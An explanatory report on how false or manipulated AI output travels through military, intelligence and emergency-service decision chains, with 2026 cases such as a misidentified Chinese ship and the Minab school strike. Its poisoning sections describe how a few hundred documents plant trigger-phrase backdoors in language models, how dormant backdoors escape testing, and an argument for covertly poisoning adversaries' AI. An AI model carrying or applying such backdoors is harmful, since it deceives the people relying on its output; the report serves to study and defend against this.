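# How corrupted or manipulated AI-generated information moves through institutional decision-making

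## What is corrupted AI-generated information, and what path does it take to a decision?

Corrupted AI-generated information is false or misleading output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whether the error is accidental or someone caused it deliberately. It matters to armies, intelligence agencies, police forces and emergency services because their staff now use AI to search, translate, summarise and draft, and colleagues who never saw the original material then act on the result. Lillis and Cohen (2026), citing anonymous sources in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, write that one such report, about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear weapons components, led US forces to plan an operation in spring 2026.

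The term covers both the output of an institution's own AI tools and AI-made material that outsiders send in, such as deepfakes. Deepfakes are realistic audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show events that never happened.

### Mistaken, manipulated and misread

Output is mistaken when nobody intended the falsehood. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, may hallucinate, or produce a false statement on its own. An image-recognition system may label a bus as a missile launcher, or a search tool may return an outdated address. Output is manipulated when somebody arranges for an AI system to report something false so that the institution will believe it.

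The difference between error and manipulation matters most to whoever has to check the information. Suppose an AI summary of a police file puts a suspect in the wrong city. If the tool simply made a mistake, anyone who opens the file will see that it contradicts the summary. If someone forged the file, the summary is faithful to it, and opening the file only seems to confirm the falsehood. The checker then has to look into provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. Tampering with the tool itself falls in between, because the falsehood is deliberate but can still be found by checking the original file. Mistakes also affect trivial and serious matters alike, whereas a manipulator chooses the subject and timing, and can plant a second item to support the first.

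Sometimes the output is correct and the reader misinterprets it. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, image-recognition models pick out potential targets in live drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around each one on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The box marks only a candidate, so an officer who takes it for a confirmed identification has misread a correct output. If that officer then writes "launcher confirmed" in a message, the next reader receives a false statement that the AI did not produce. Training or a clearer display would fix this, since the data itself is correct. It is a separate failure when correct information never arrives, as with the analyst's note that, according to The Decoder's *The US military used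 AI to pick thousands of targets*, went unread before a missile struck an Iranian school in February 2026.

### From raw material to commander

In an institution, some people gather information and others make decisions, so false information has to pass from the first group to the second before it can do harm. For example, a fabricated report that an air-defence battery has moved into a harbour town does harm only once it reaches someone who decides how to respond.

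The information starts as raw material, such as a satellite image with some vehicles in it, an intercepted phone call, or a few posts by people who live nearby. Each person who collects this material sees their own stream in full but usually sees no others, so whoever recorded the phone call has probably never looked at the image.

An analyst combines the streams and judges what they mean. On the traditional path, only the analyst has the evidence and the conclusion side by side. The analyst knows that the image was hazy and that the caller may have been repeating gossip.

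The analyst then writes an intelligence product, a finished report in a standard format for the people who plan or decide. The report leaves out most of the evidence, partly to keep it short and partly for secrecy, since a full account of the phone call could reveal how the agency heard it. It gives a judgement, a word or two about confidence, and a general description of the sources. A supervisor reviews the draft and can ask for the underlying material but, like every later reader, starts from the analyst's prose.

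The planning staff, the officers or officials who turn reports into options and orders, normally see only the product. They mark the battery on a map and either route aircraft around the harbour or draw up a strike. The commander or minister then chooses among the options, often after a short briefing. That person has the authority to ask where the claim came from, but those in the room may be unable to answer, because the briefer has usually read the product and never seen the image.

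Decision-makers may well question advice when they know it comes from a machine. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise in which technology and regional experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts, who knew they were dealing with an AI, immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. But a minister who reads a conventional report may have no indication that a chatbot supplied its central claim.

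### The shorter path in an emergency service

In a fire brigade, an ambulance service or a police control room, information passes through far fewer people. A member of the public calls or sends a photograph, a call-taker or dispatcher (often the same person) decides what kind of event it is and how urgent, and a crew sets off. The dispatcher hears the caller's voice and can ask questions, while the crew gets an address, a category and perhaps a line of text. Nobody writes a report, there is no separate planning staff, and usually nobody reviews the decision before the vehicle moves.

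One advantage of this path over the military one is that the crew can see on arrival whether there is a fire. But by then the service has committed a vehicle that somebody else may need, and armed officers who expect a gunman may do something irreversible in their first seconds at the door. A missile strike allows no such check, so any checking on the military path has to happen before launch.

AI has begun to shorten this path further. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described an AI agent that his team built with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military for the White House's football World Cup task force. The agent produces spot reports, which are brief alerts about something that has just happened, and it cut the work from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick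 said this gives officials more time to respond. These figures come from the tool's builder, who gave none for accuracy.

### Where the AI tools sit

AI tools are now used at nearly every step of the intelligence path. Their largest effect is on analysts, who increasingly start from a machine's conclusions rather than raw material.

Software scans imagery first, and people look at what it flags, because there is too much for people to review themselves. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Maven also fuses sources, putting drone video, radar, intercepts and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of the project behind Maven, has said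 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Fusion saves much of that time, but gathering the data was also how analysts learned what their evidence looked like, and someone who starts with a finished map has to go back to the sources deliberately to find out.

Language models add another layer. CSIS explains that in Maven they let users ask questions in plain language, work through uploaded documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reported, citing several sources, that tools such as Anthropic's model Claude flagged potential targets for commanders in the 2026 war with Iran. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plans to have assistants help analysts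 draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends, and that it tested 300 AI projects in a year, in areas that included translation. The verification role matters because AI would help check findings that AI also helped produce.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed the report in April 2026. Ellis expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, but said that humans would go on making the important decisions. That places the human at the end of the path, among the people who see conclusions. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that supplied Maven's image-recognition models, went further in a statement that SoylentNews reposted, describing a plan for Maven to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June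 2026.

AI is also used to alter a product before it reaches its readers. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress in May 2026 that AI "bots" had turned top-secret intelligence into secret versions within seconds, so that troops could share it with drone operators during the Iran war. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported the remark as an example of time saved. Readers with access only to the secret version cannot compare it with the original, so they cannot tell if the conversion drops a "possibly".

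Maven shows planning staff the aircraft or weapons available for a strike, ranked by time, distance and fuel, and the user can order the strike on the same screen. Software that gathers or ranks information, or recommends actions, for a person who decides is called a decision support system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same job used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Each transfer took time, but it also gave someone a chance to look at the detection and question it.

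The pace leaves little time to question each recommendation. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Whitworth said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also reports that a US Army corps using Maven matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war with roughly 20 people. If those 20 people had to split 1,000 recommendations an hour between them, each would have 72 seconds per target. This is only a hypothetical limit, because the two figures come from different settings and no source describes a cell working at that rate. CSIS holds that analysts remain responsible for validating the machine's labels and that the speed does not reduce rigour, but it gives no error rates to support the second claim.

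### How many people use them

The best public usage figures are American. GenAI.mil, a portal through which Pentagon staff use commercial models such as Gemini and ChatGPT, opened in December 2025. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense) says over 1.3 million people used it within five months. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026), gave a figure of over 1.6 million in June. Citing a senior official's remarks, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that by late September 1.7 million people out of a workforce of 3 million had used the portal, and about 500,000 were using generative AI nearly every day. Roughly 80,000 did so before the portal opened. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that a day after those remarks Stanley spoke of up to 2 million users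 a week, which is more than the total who had ever used the portal according to the other figures. The lower figures deserve more trust because they are consistent from month to month.

These counts show exposure to AI but are weak evidence of its use in intelligence work. GenAI.mil began as a tool for back-office tasks on an unclassified network, and anyone who has used it even once, such as to edit an email, counts as a user. But the War Department now has agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, and officials told Harper's conference audience that the models would reach the secret and top-secret systems too.

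Maven is closer to the decisions. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and, according to Harper, more than 100,000 in September 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites US officials as saying that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day and helped them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran war. The Marines now use a Maven application, instead of a manual process, to file situation reports, the routine updates that units send up the chain. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO's own version became fully operational on 22 June 2026, with clearance for classified networks. None of these numbers can show what share of finished intelligence products now contains machine-written claims.

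### What "robust" means

Since real cases are few and often secret, much of the evidence on how institutions cope comes from simulations. In a wargame, people make decisions in an invented conflict or crisis and face the consequences. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an unfolding scenario. An inject is new information that the organisers give the players during the exercise, such as a video that may or may not be genuine.

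Here, an institution is robust against corrupted information if its people notice the falsehood, trace it and correct it before they take an action that cannot be undone. Noticing means that somebody doubts the harbour report. Tracing means finding where the error came in and everyone who has received it since, because other products may repeat it by then. Correcting means that the people about to act receive the correction and change their plans. The deadline depends on the action, since planners can redraw a flight route in the afternoon but nobody can recall a missile after it lands.

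Even a prompt correction cannot prevent some consequences. Chivvis and Kavanagh's scenario included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, and they concluded that public demands for a tougher response might be unstoppable by the time anyone proved the video false. Such a video influences a minister through voters, without first passing through an analyst.

A fair test of robustness also has to count the true reports that people rejected or received too late, along with the false ones they caught. An agency that threw away every AI-assisted report would never act on a false one, but it would miss the real battery in the harbour.

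## How does false material get into what an AI system reports?

False material gets into an AI system's reports in five main ways, and which check will expose it depends on how it got in. A language model can hallucinate, or a system can accurately repeat a record that is stale or wrong. Someone can also poison the data a model learns from or the sources it looks up, or supply fabricated media that the system or an analyst takes as real.

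### Hallucination

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, based on its training and the text so far. Nothing in that process requires the finished sentence to be true. When the training data covered a subject thoroughly, the likely wording is usually also true. But if someone asks who commands a minor naval base, the model may have almost no relevant information and still produce a name, a rank and a date of appointment, in the same confident prose it uses for everything else.

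How often this happens depends on the task and on how readily the model admits ignorance. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in *AA-Omniscience*. It rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, but not declining to answer. Their company, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, launched a harder version in October 2026. The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. A model that answers 60 questions in 100 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30 has a rate of 25 percent, even though it gave wrong answers to only 10 percent of the questions.

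On that measure Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68 percent. But its net score, which is roughly right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, was only 46, so it must have got about 22 in 100 wrong. That means it gave a false answer to around two-thirds of the questions it failed to get right. The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, gives about 59 right and 5 wrong. An intelligence staff might reasonably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, which answers fewer questions correctly but more often declines to answer instead of giving a false answer.

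These figures don't measure how often models make errors on ordinary requests, because the firm removed the questions that models now find easy. The test also measures what models recall unaided, whereas an analyst would normally let the model search or give it documents.

Models can still hallucinate often when they have web search. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, with follow-up questions after each, and told the models to cite sources for their factual claims. For all but the programming questions, an automated judge looked up each source, reading the full text where necessary, and checked that it existed and supported the claim. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent without search. The questions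 were hard by design, and the judge disagreed with human annotators on about 12 percent of its decisions about content. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these rates are probably out of date.

In one common error, a model cited a real and relevant document for details it does not contain. A supervisor who checks only that the cited document exists would approve such a claim. Hallucinations also became more frequent later in a conversation, as models built on their own earlier mistakes, so the risk is higher for an analyst who works for hours in a single chat.

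Summaries are easier to check. Vectara, a company that ranks models by their hallucination rates, has models summarize a private collection of articles and measures how consistent each summary is with its article. An analyst can make the same comparison by hand if the original document is still attached to the summary, but the two are often separated on the way from analyst to commander.

### Records that were already wrong

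Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but the army moved out four years ago and a clinic moved in. An AI system that relies on the database will report a barracks even when it works as designed, and checking its output against the database won't reveal the error. An outdated record of this kind contributed to the missile strike on the Iranian school in Minab.

Hallucination tests mostly miss errors caused by stale data. Fan and colleagues deliberately separate stale data and retrieval errors, such as a search that returns the wrong document, from hallucination because they reflect different weaknesses. That separation is sensible for comparing models, but it means a system could get a perfect score and still repeatedly send people to old addresses. The error rate depends on how well the institution maintains its own files, so no published benchmark of language models can measure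 it.

A model's own knowledge also goes out of date, because its training data stops at a certain date. If someone asks a model without a search tool where a brigade has its headquarters, it can only answer as of that date, and it may not mention the date.

AI can make old records more dangerous without changing them, because it can obscure their age. A clerk who took a paper file from a cabinet could see the date on the cover. On a map that combines data from several sources, a four-year-old entry about a building may appear beside this morning's drone video with the same kind of symbol. Users can guard against this by checking when someone last verified the entry and then looking at the building again.

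### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text from the internet, where anyone can publish. An attacker can exploit this by publishing false or rigged material, which is called data poisoning. The attack works only if a web crawler collects the material, the developer's filters let it through, and the model learns from it as the attacker intended.

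Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents an attacker would need if all of them got into the training text. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text that taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only under a specific condition, is called a backdoor.

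In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise the model, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few at any size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

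The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in two other experiments. In one, the team taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The resulting model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

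But the figure of 250 applies only to the gibberish test. Gibberish is easy to measure, and earlier work had found it easier to instil than more complex behaviour. It is also easy to notice, since an analyst who receives a page of random syllables knows immediately that the tool is broken. The experiment did not test whether an attacker could make a model report, in fluent prose, that a certain port is undefended. To do that, the attacker would have to teach the model a specific falsehood that competes with any true material about the port in its training data. In its account of the study, Anthropic calls the test behaviour "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

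The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the safety training that commercial models get before release. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study also assumed that the attacker could get documents into the training set, which Anthropic regards as the main difficulty.

The researchers poisoned models that they had built or adapted themselves, and their results suggest that clean training may sometimes remove a backdoor. Some commentary has overstated these findings. In Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, the analyst Mark Ginsberg writes that the UK institute published evidence of hostile content in the data behind widely used models, and that full retraining is the only fix.

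Evidence from the open web is patchier. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab (DFRLab) audited Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take training text. The lab looked for pages from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish Russian propaganda in bulk. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, though each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion items.

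The lab tested whether archived propaganda reaches a model by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. The archive had captured the article at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost word for word. The same method produced nothing for another Russian operation, whose site had nearly 10,000 archived pages. The lab could not properly test Pravda itself because most of its output is newer than the model's training data.

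The presence of a page in the archive does not show that a model learned it. A raw model that can reproduce an RT article from its first sentence has memorised the text, which is different from a finished chatbot asserting the article's claim in answer to a neutral question. DFRLab's tests do not support its confidence that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses".

### Poison that lies dormant

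A backdoor is worrying for an institution mainly because nothing happens until someone triggers it. The poisoned models in the study by Souly and colleagues wrote ordinary text when the trigger was absent, and in the German experiment even similar-looking phrases generally failed to activate the backdoor. An agency that tested such a model before buying it would see a normal product unless one of its test questions happened to contain the trigger.

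Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), calls this dormant poisoning and argues that the trigger could be a crisis or a particular operational setting. An adversary could then poison a model in peacetime and have the effect appear in war, when staff have the least time to check anything. Defenders would also be unsure which of their models were clean, and a commander who suspects every tool may abandon a sound one.

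In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, urges the United States to covertly poison its adversaries' military AI. Conti discusses slow, cumulative distortions and backdoors that activate only under specific conditions. Conti considers a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme the surest method, but also the hardest. Conti also warns that American systems are vulnerable to the same attacks, partly because they rely on commercial and open-source data.

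The case for dormant poisoning of military systems rests on a laboratory demonstration of the mechanism and a plausible motive, not on a documented attack. Hershkovitz's four illustrative cases include a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016 and a study of a drug-dosing model, but none involves dormant poisoning of a military system.

### Poisoned sources and the Pravda dispute

Many AI tools look things up before they answer. The software turns the user's question into a search, pulls passages from the web or an internal archive, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Someone who gets a false page into the search results can therefore change an answer without touching the model, perhaps within hours. The problem is also quicker to fix. DFRLab points out that an operator can block the offending website but has no comparable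 way to block something a model learned in training.

Most of the public argument about this route concerns the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with material to influence language models. It described its evidence in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) later presented an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. As evidence of intent, they quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who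 had told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

The audit used 15 false stories that the network had spread between 2022 and early 2025. According to The Decoder, about 48 percent of the chatbots' answers debunked the stories and another 18 percent were inconclusive.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. Working from Britain and Switzerland on a single day in April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each to allow for random variation, and collected 416 answers. Five percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but about a third of those that cited one without supporting the claim presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting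 reports".

The researchers' explanation is the data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If somebody asks about a named laboratory in Armenia and only Pravda has written about it, a search will return Pravda. The 34 citations fit this account, since 14 came in response to NewsGuard's narrow questions and 20 in response to equally narrow ones that the team wrote to match Pravda stories. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

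The academic study is the more transparent of the two, and its 5 percent is a better estimate of what an ordinary user might see in those chatbots. It is weaker on manipulation. Only three of its 13 questions were broad, so its contrast between broad and narrow questions has very little evidence behind it. The researchers reason that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but a propagandist might be content to dominate the answers to narrow ones. A data void can explain how a false page reaches the top of the results, but not why someone wrote it. The researchers accept that someone can create a void on purpose, and Lawfare describes both patterns, with some falsehoods ending up in chatbot answers after a campaign aimed at human readers and others planted there deliberately.

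Later research suggests that Russian state sources, though not necessarily Pravda, often appear in chatbots' answers. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* describes a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Nearly one in five answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. Referring to an outlet doesn't mean endorsing it, and an answer about the Kremlin's position may have good reason to quote the Kremlin.

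The data-void explanation is less reassuring for an intelligence agency than for the public, because analysts routinely ask highly specific questions about poorly covered topics. Alyukov and colleagues reassure the public on the grounds that people seldom ask such questions. An analyst who wants to know about one depot outside a small town is working under the conditions in which those chatbots cited Pravda.

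### A base that people and machines share

Hershkovitz argues that checking an AI system's answer against another source can fail, because human analysts and AI systems now draw on many of the same resources, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets. If someone corrupts those, Hershkovitz warns in the memorandum, "both may reason from the same corrupted base." Unlike ordinary propaganda, which has to persuade the person who sees it, poisoned material can reach an analyst as a neutral summary from a trusted tool, and the analyst may never see the original.

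There is some evidence that chatbots and Wikipedia draw on some of the same sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported in 2025 that Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites and that Pravda content appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The answers did not disclose the network's links to Russia. An analyst who doubts a chatbot's claim about troop movements at a port might find the same claim on Wikipedia and conclude that two sources agree, when both rely on one website.

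The argument applies best to work from open sources. An agency with its own satellite image of the port can break the loop by checking the image, which no propagandist could have edited on Wikipedia. Police forces, emergency services, and intelligence staff working on places that nobody has photographed have fewer such resources. Nobody knows how often a shared falsehood has survived a human check in practice. Hershkovitz lists wargames and simulations among the gaps in research and recommends exercises in which analysts receive AI output that is plausible but unreliable.

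### Fabricated media

A deepfake puts the falsehood in the input, so every tool that processes it afterwards may work correctly and still report something false. Speech-recognition software can accurately transcribe a cloned voice, an image model can mark a tank that exists only in the picture, and a language model can summarise both results without adding an error.

Processing can also remove clues that the material is false. Someone who listens to a forged phone call may notice odd breathing or a flat tone, but a transcript preserves neither. Checking the original file helps, as does asking who supplied it and whether a second camera recorded the same event or a witness saw it.

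A forger needs only a way to deliver the file, not access to the institution's systems or knowledge of how its models work. Ginsberg writes that Iran has used AI-generated content in its disinformation campaigns for years, and notes that the Pentagon is paying for tools that detect such forgeries. Ginsberg complains that these tools do nothing about poisoned models. This is correct, because a deepfake detector examines images, video or sound and so can't catch a false paragraph written by a chatbot.

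### How the five compare

Checking an AI system's output against its source reliably exposes only hallucination. A stale record, a poisoned web page or a good deepfake will match the output, just like the forged police file. If the fault comes from the model's training, there may be no source to check, so whoever verifies the claim needs evidence that did not come from the model.

| Entry point | Who can cause it | How visible it is | Which check would reveal it |
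|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Nobody has to; any language model can do it unprompted | Hard to see in fluent prose, especially beside a genuine citation | Open the cited source and look for the claim itself |
| Stale or wrong record | Whoever failed to update or correct the entry | Invisible in the output, which matches the database | Find out when someone last verified the entry, then look again at the place or person |
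| Poisoned training data | Anyone who can publish where developers collect text, though success is uncertain; an insider has better odds | Almost none; a dormant backdoor shows nothing until its trigger appears | Compare the claim with evidence from outside the model; audit the training data if the developer allows it |
| Poisoned retrieved source | Anyone who can publish online or add a file to the archive that the system searches | Fairly visible if the tool lists its sources | Find out who published the source and whether anyone independent confirms it |
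| Fabricated media | Anyone with generation software and a way to deliver the file | Varies with quality, and falls once software has transcribed or summarised it | Examine the original file and its provenance, and look for a second recording or witness |

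## How did false information reach US military operations through AI tools in 2026?

In two cases from the 2026 war with Iran, false information passed through AI tools and reached a US military operation. In one, a chatbot misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and officials caught the mistake shortly before an armed team was due to board. In the other, a target database still listed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as a naval facility, and nobody caught the mistake before missiles destroyed the school. Most of what the public knows about both cases comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the ship, and by mid-October it had not released its inquiry into the school.

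### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September 2026, months after the event. Many other outlets repeated it, but they relied on CNN's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's cargo manifest. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that the ship's destination was not reported either.

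The retellings differ on how secret material reached the chatbot. Israel National News reports that the chatbot itself combined open-source information with signals intelligence (intercepted communications) held by the government. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a close Romanian rendering of CNN's text, gives the same account and places the intercepts in government databases. But in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gathered both kinds of material and fed them to the chatbot. A chatbot would need access to classified systems to search intercepts itself, whereas an analyst could paste text into almost any tool. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was commercial or government-built. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*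 adds that it may or may not have been GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own portal.

One of CNN's sources called the error a hallucination. It may have been, but outsiders don't know what the real cargo was, so they can't tell whether the chatbot invented an item or misjudged a real one. If the manifest listed vacuum pumps, for example, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, a chatbot that reported them as "centrifuge components" would have exaggerated real evidence. A supervisor who checked the manifest would find the pumps there, so this error would be much harder to expose than an invented item.

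The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Știrile ProTV describes this as the kind of document that military officials trust, and Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that recipients treated it as regular intelligence. Officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked into the report later, so it evidently wasn't clearly labeled as AI-assisted. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, it is also unclear which checks the report passed before it went out and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* states that the analyst missed the error, which is the most likely explanation but has not been established.

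Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The evidence that there was an operation is therefore stronger than the evidence of how far it got.

Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials reviewed the underlying intelligence, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called it off. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", while the other retellings mention only officials. Nobody has reported what prompted the review. A routine check before any boarding would probably catch similar errors, but if this one depended on somebody's hunch, the next false report might get through. It is also unclear whether the military withdrew the report from everyone who had received it.

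The best-known line about the case, that the report "almost started a war", is one insider's opinion of how China would have reacted to a boarding. The Maritime Executive expected that a boarding would have caused a significant diplomatic incident. It judged that the episode only wasted resources, since officials stopped in time, and reported that the ship continued its voyage.

One source said similar hallucinations have occurred in the intelligence community since AI tools spread through the government. Several sources told CNN that younger analysts in particular tend to trust the tools too readily, and some intelligence officials said AI has increased the pressure to publish quickly. These accounts are plausible, but they include no count of errors or comparison between younger and older staff.

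### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. The fullest account of what the Pentagon's investigators found is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times carried as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on officials who took part in the inquiry and more than two dozen other people, all anonymous.

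Counts of the dead from the Minab school strike differ. The final figure from Minab's prosecutor is 156, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, and Amnesty International gives the same totals.

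The false information was about the building's use. In 2013 the building was part of the same compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance to the school, and an image from 2018 showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, an article from the Slovenian outlet 24ur. *Culisele atacului american*, Antena 3's Romanian version of a CNN report from July, adds that images from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

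Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), told Congress the school was on an active Guard missile base. US forces were attacking a Guard facility next door that day, but the school had been fenced off from it, with a separate entrance, for about ten years.

### A correction that never reached the database

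An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool. According to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, an earlier Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, the tool had no link to the official database US forces use to develop targets, and the information never reached commanders. At least two of the systems analysts use to record remarks on imagery have historically lacked such a link.

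The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. It is the national database for target lists and no-strike lists, which name places US forces should not attack. The Pentagon plans to replace it with the more automated Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but the change is years behind schedule. Both systems are in use, and authoritative targeting data still relies on MIDB. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called MIDB "unable to meet current needs".

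Staff reviewed the building several more times after 2019, but nobody updated its entry. The New York Times, cited by Bloomberg, reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. Even a picture from 2019 would probably have shown the pitch and the play markings, so old imagery may not fully explain the error. Reviewers may not have been looking for a playground because the building was listed as a "naval facility".

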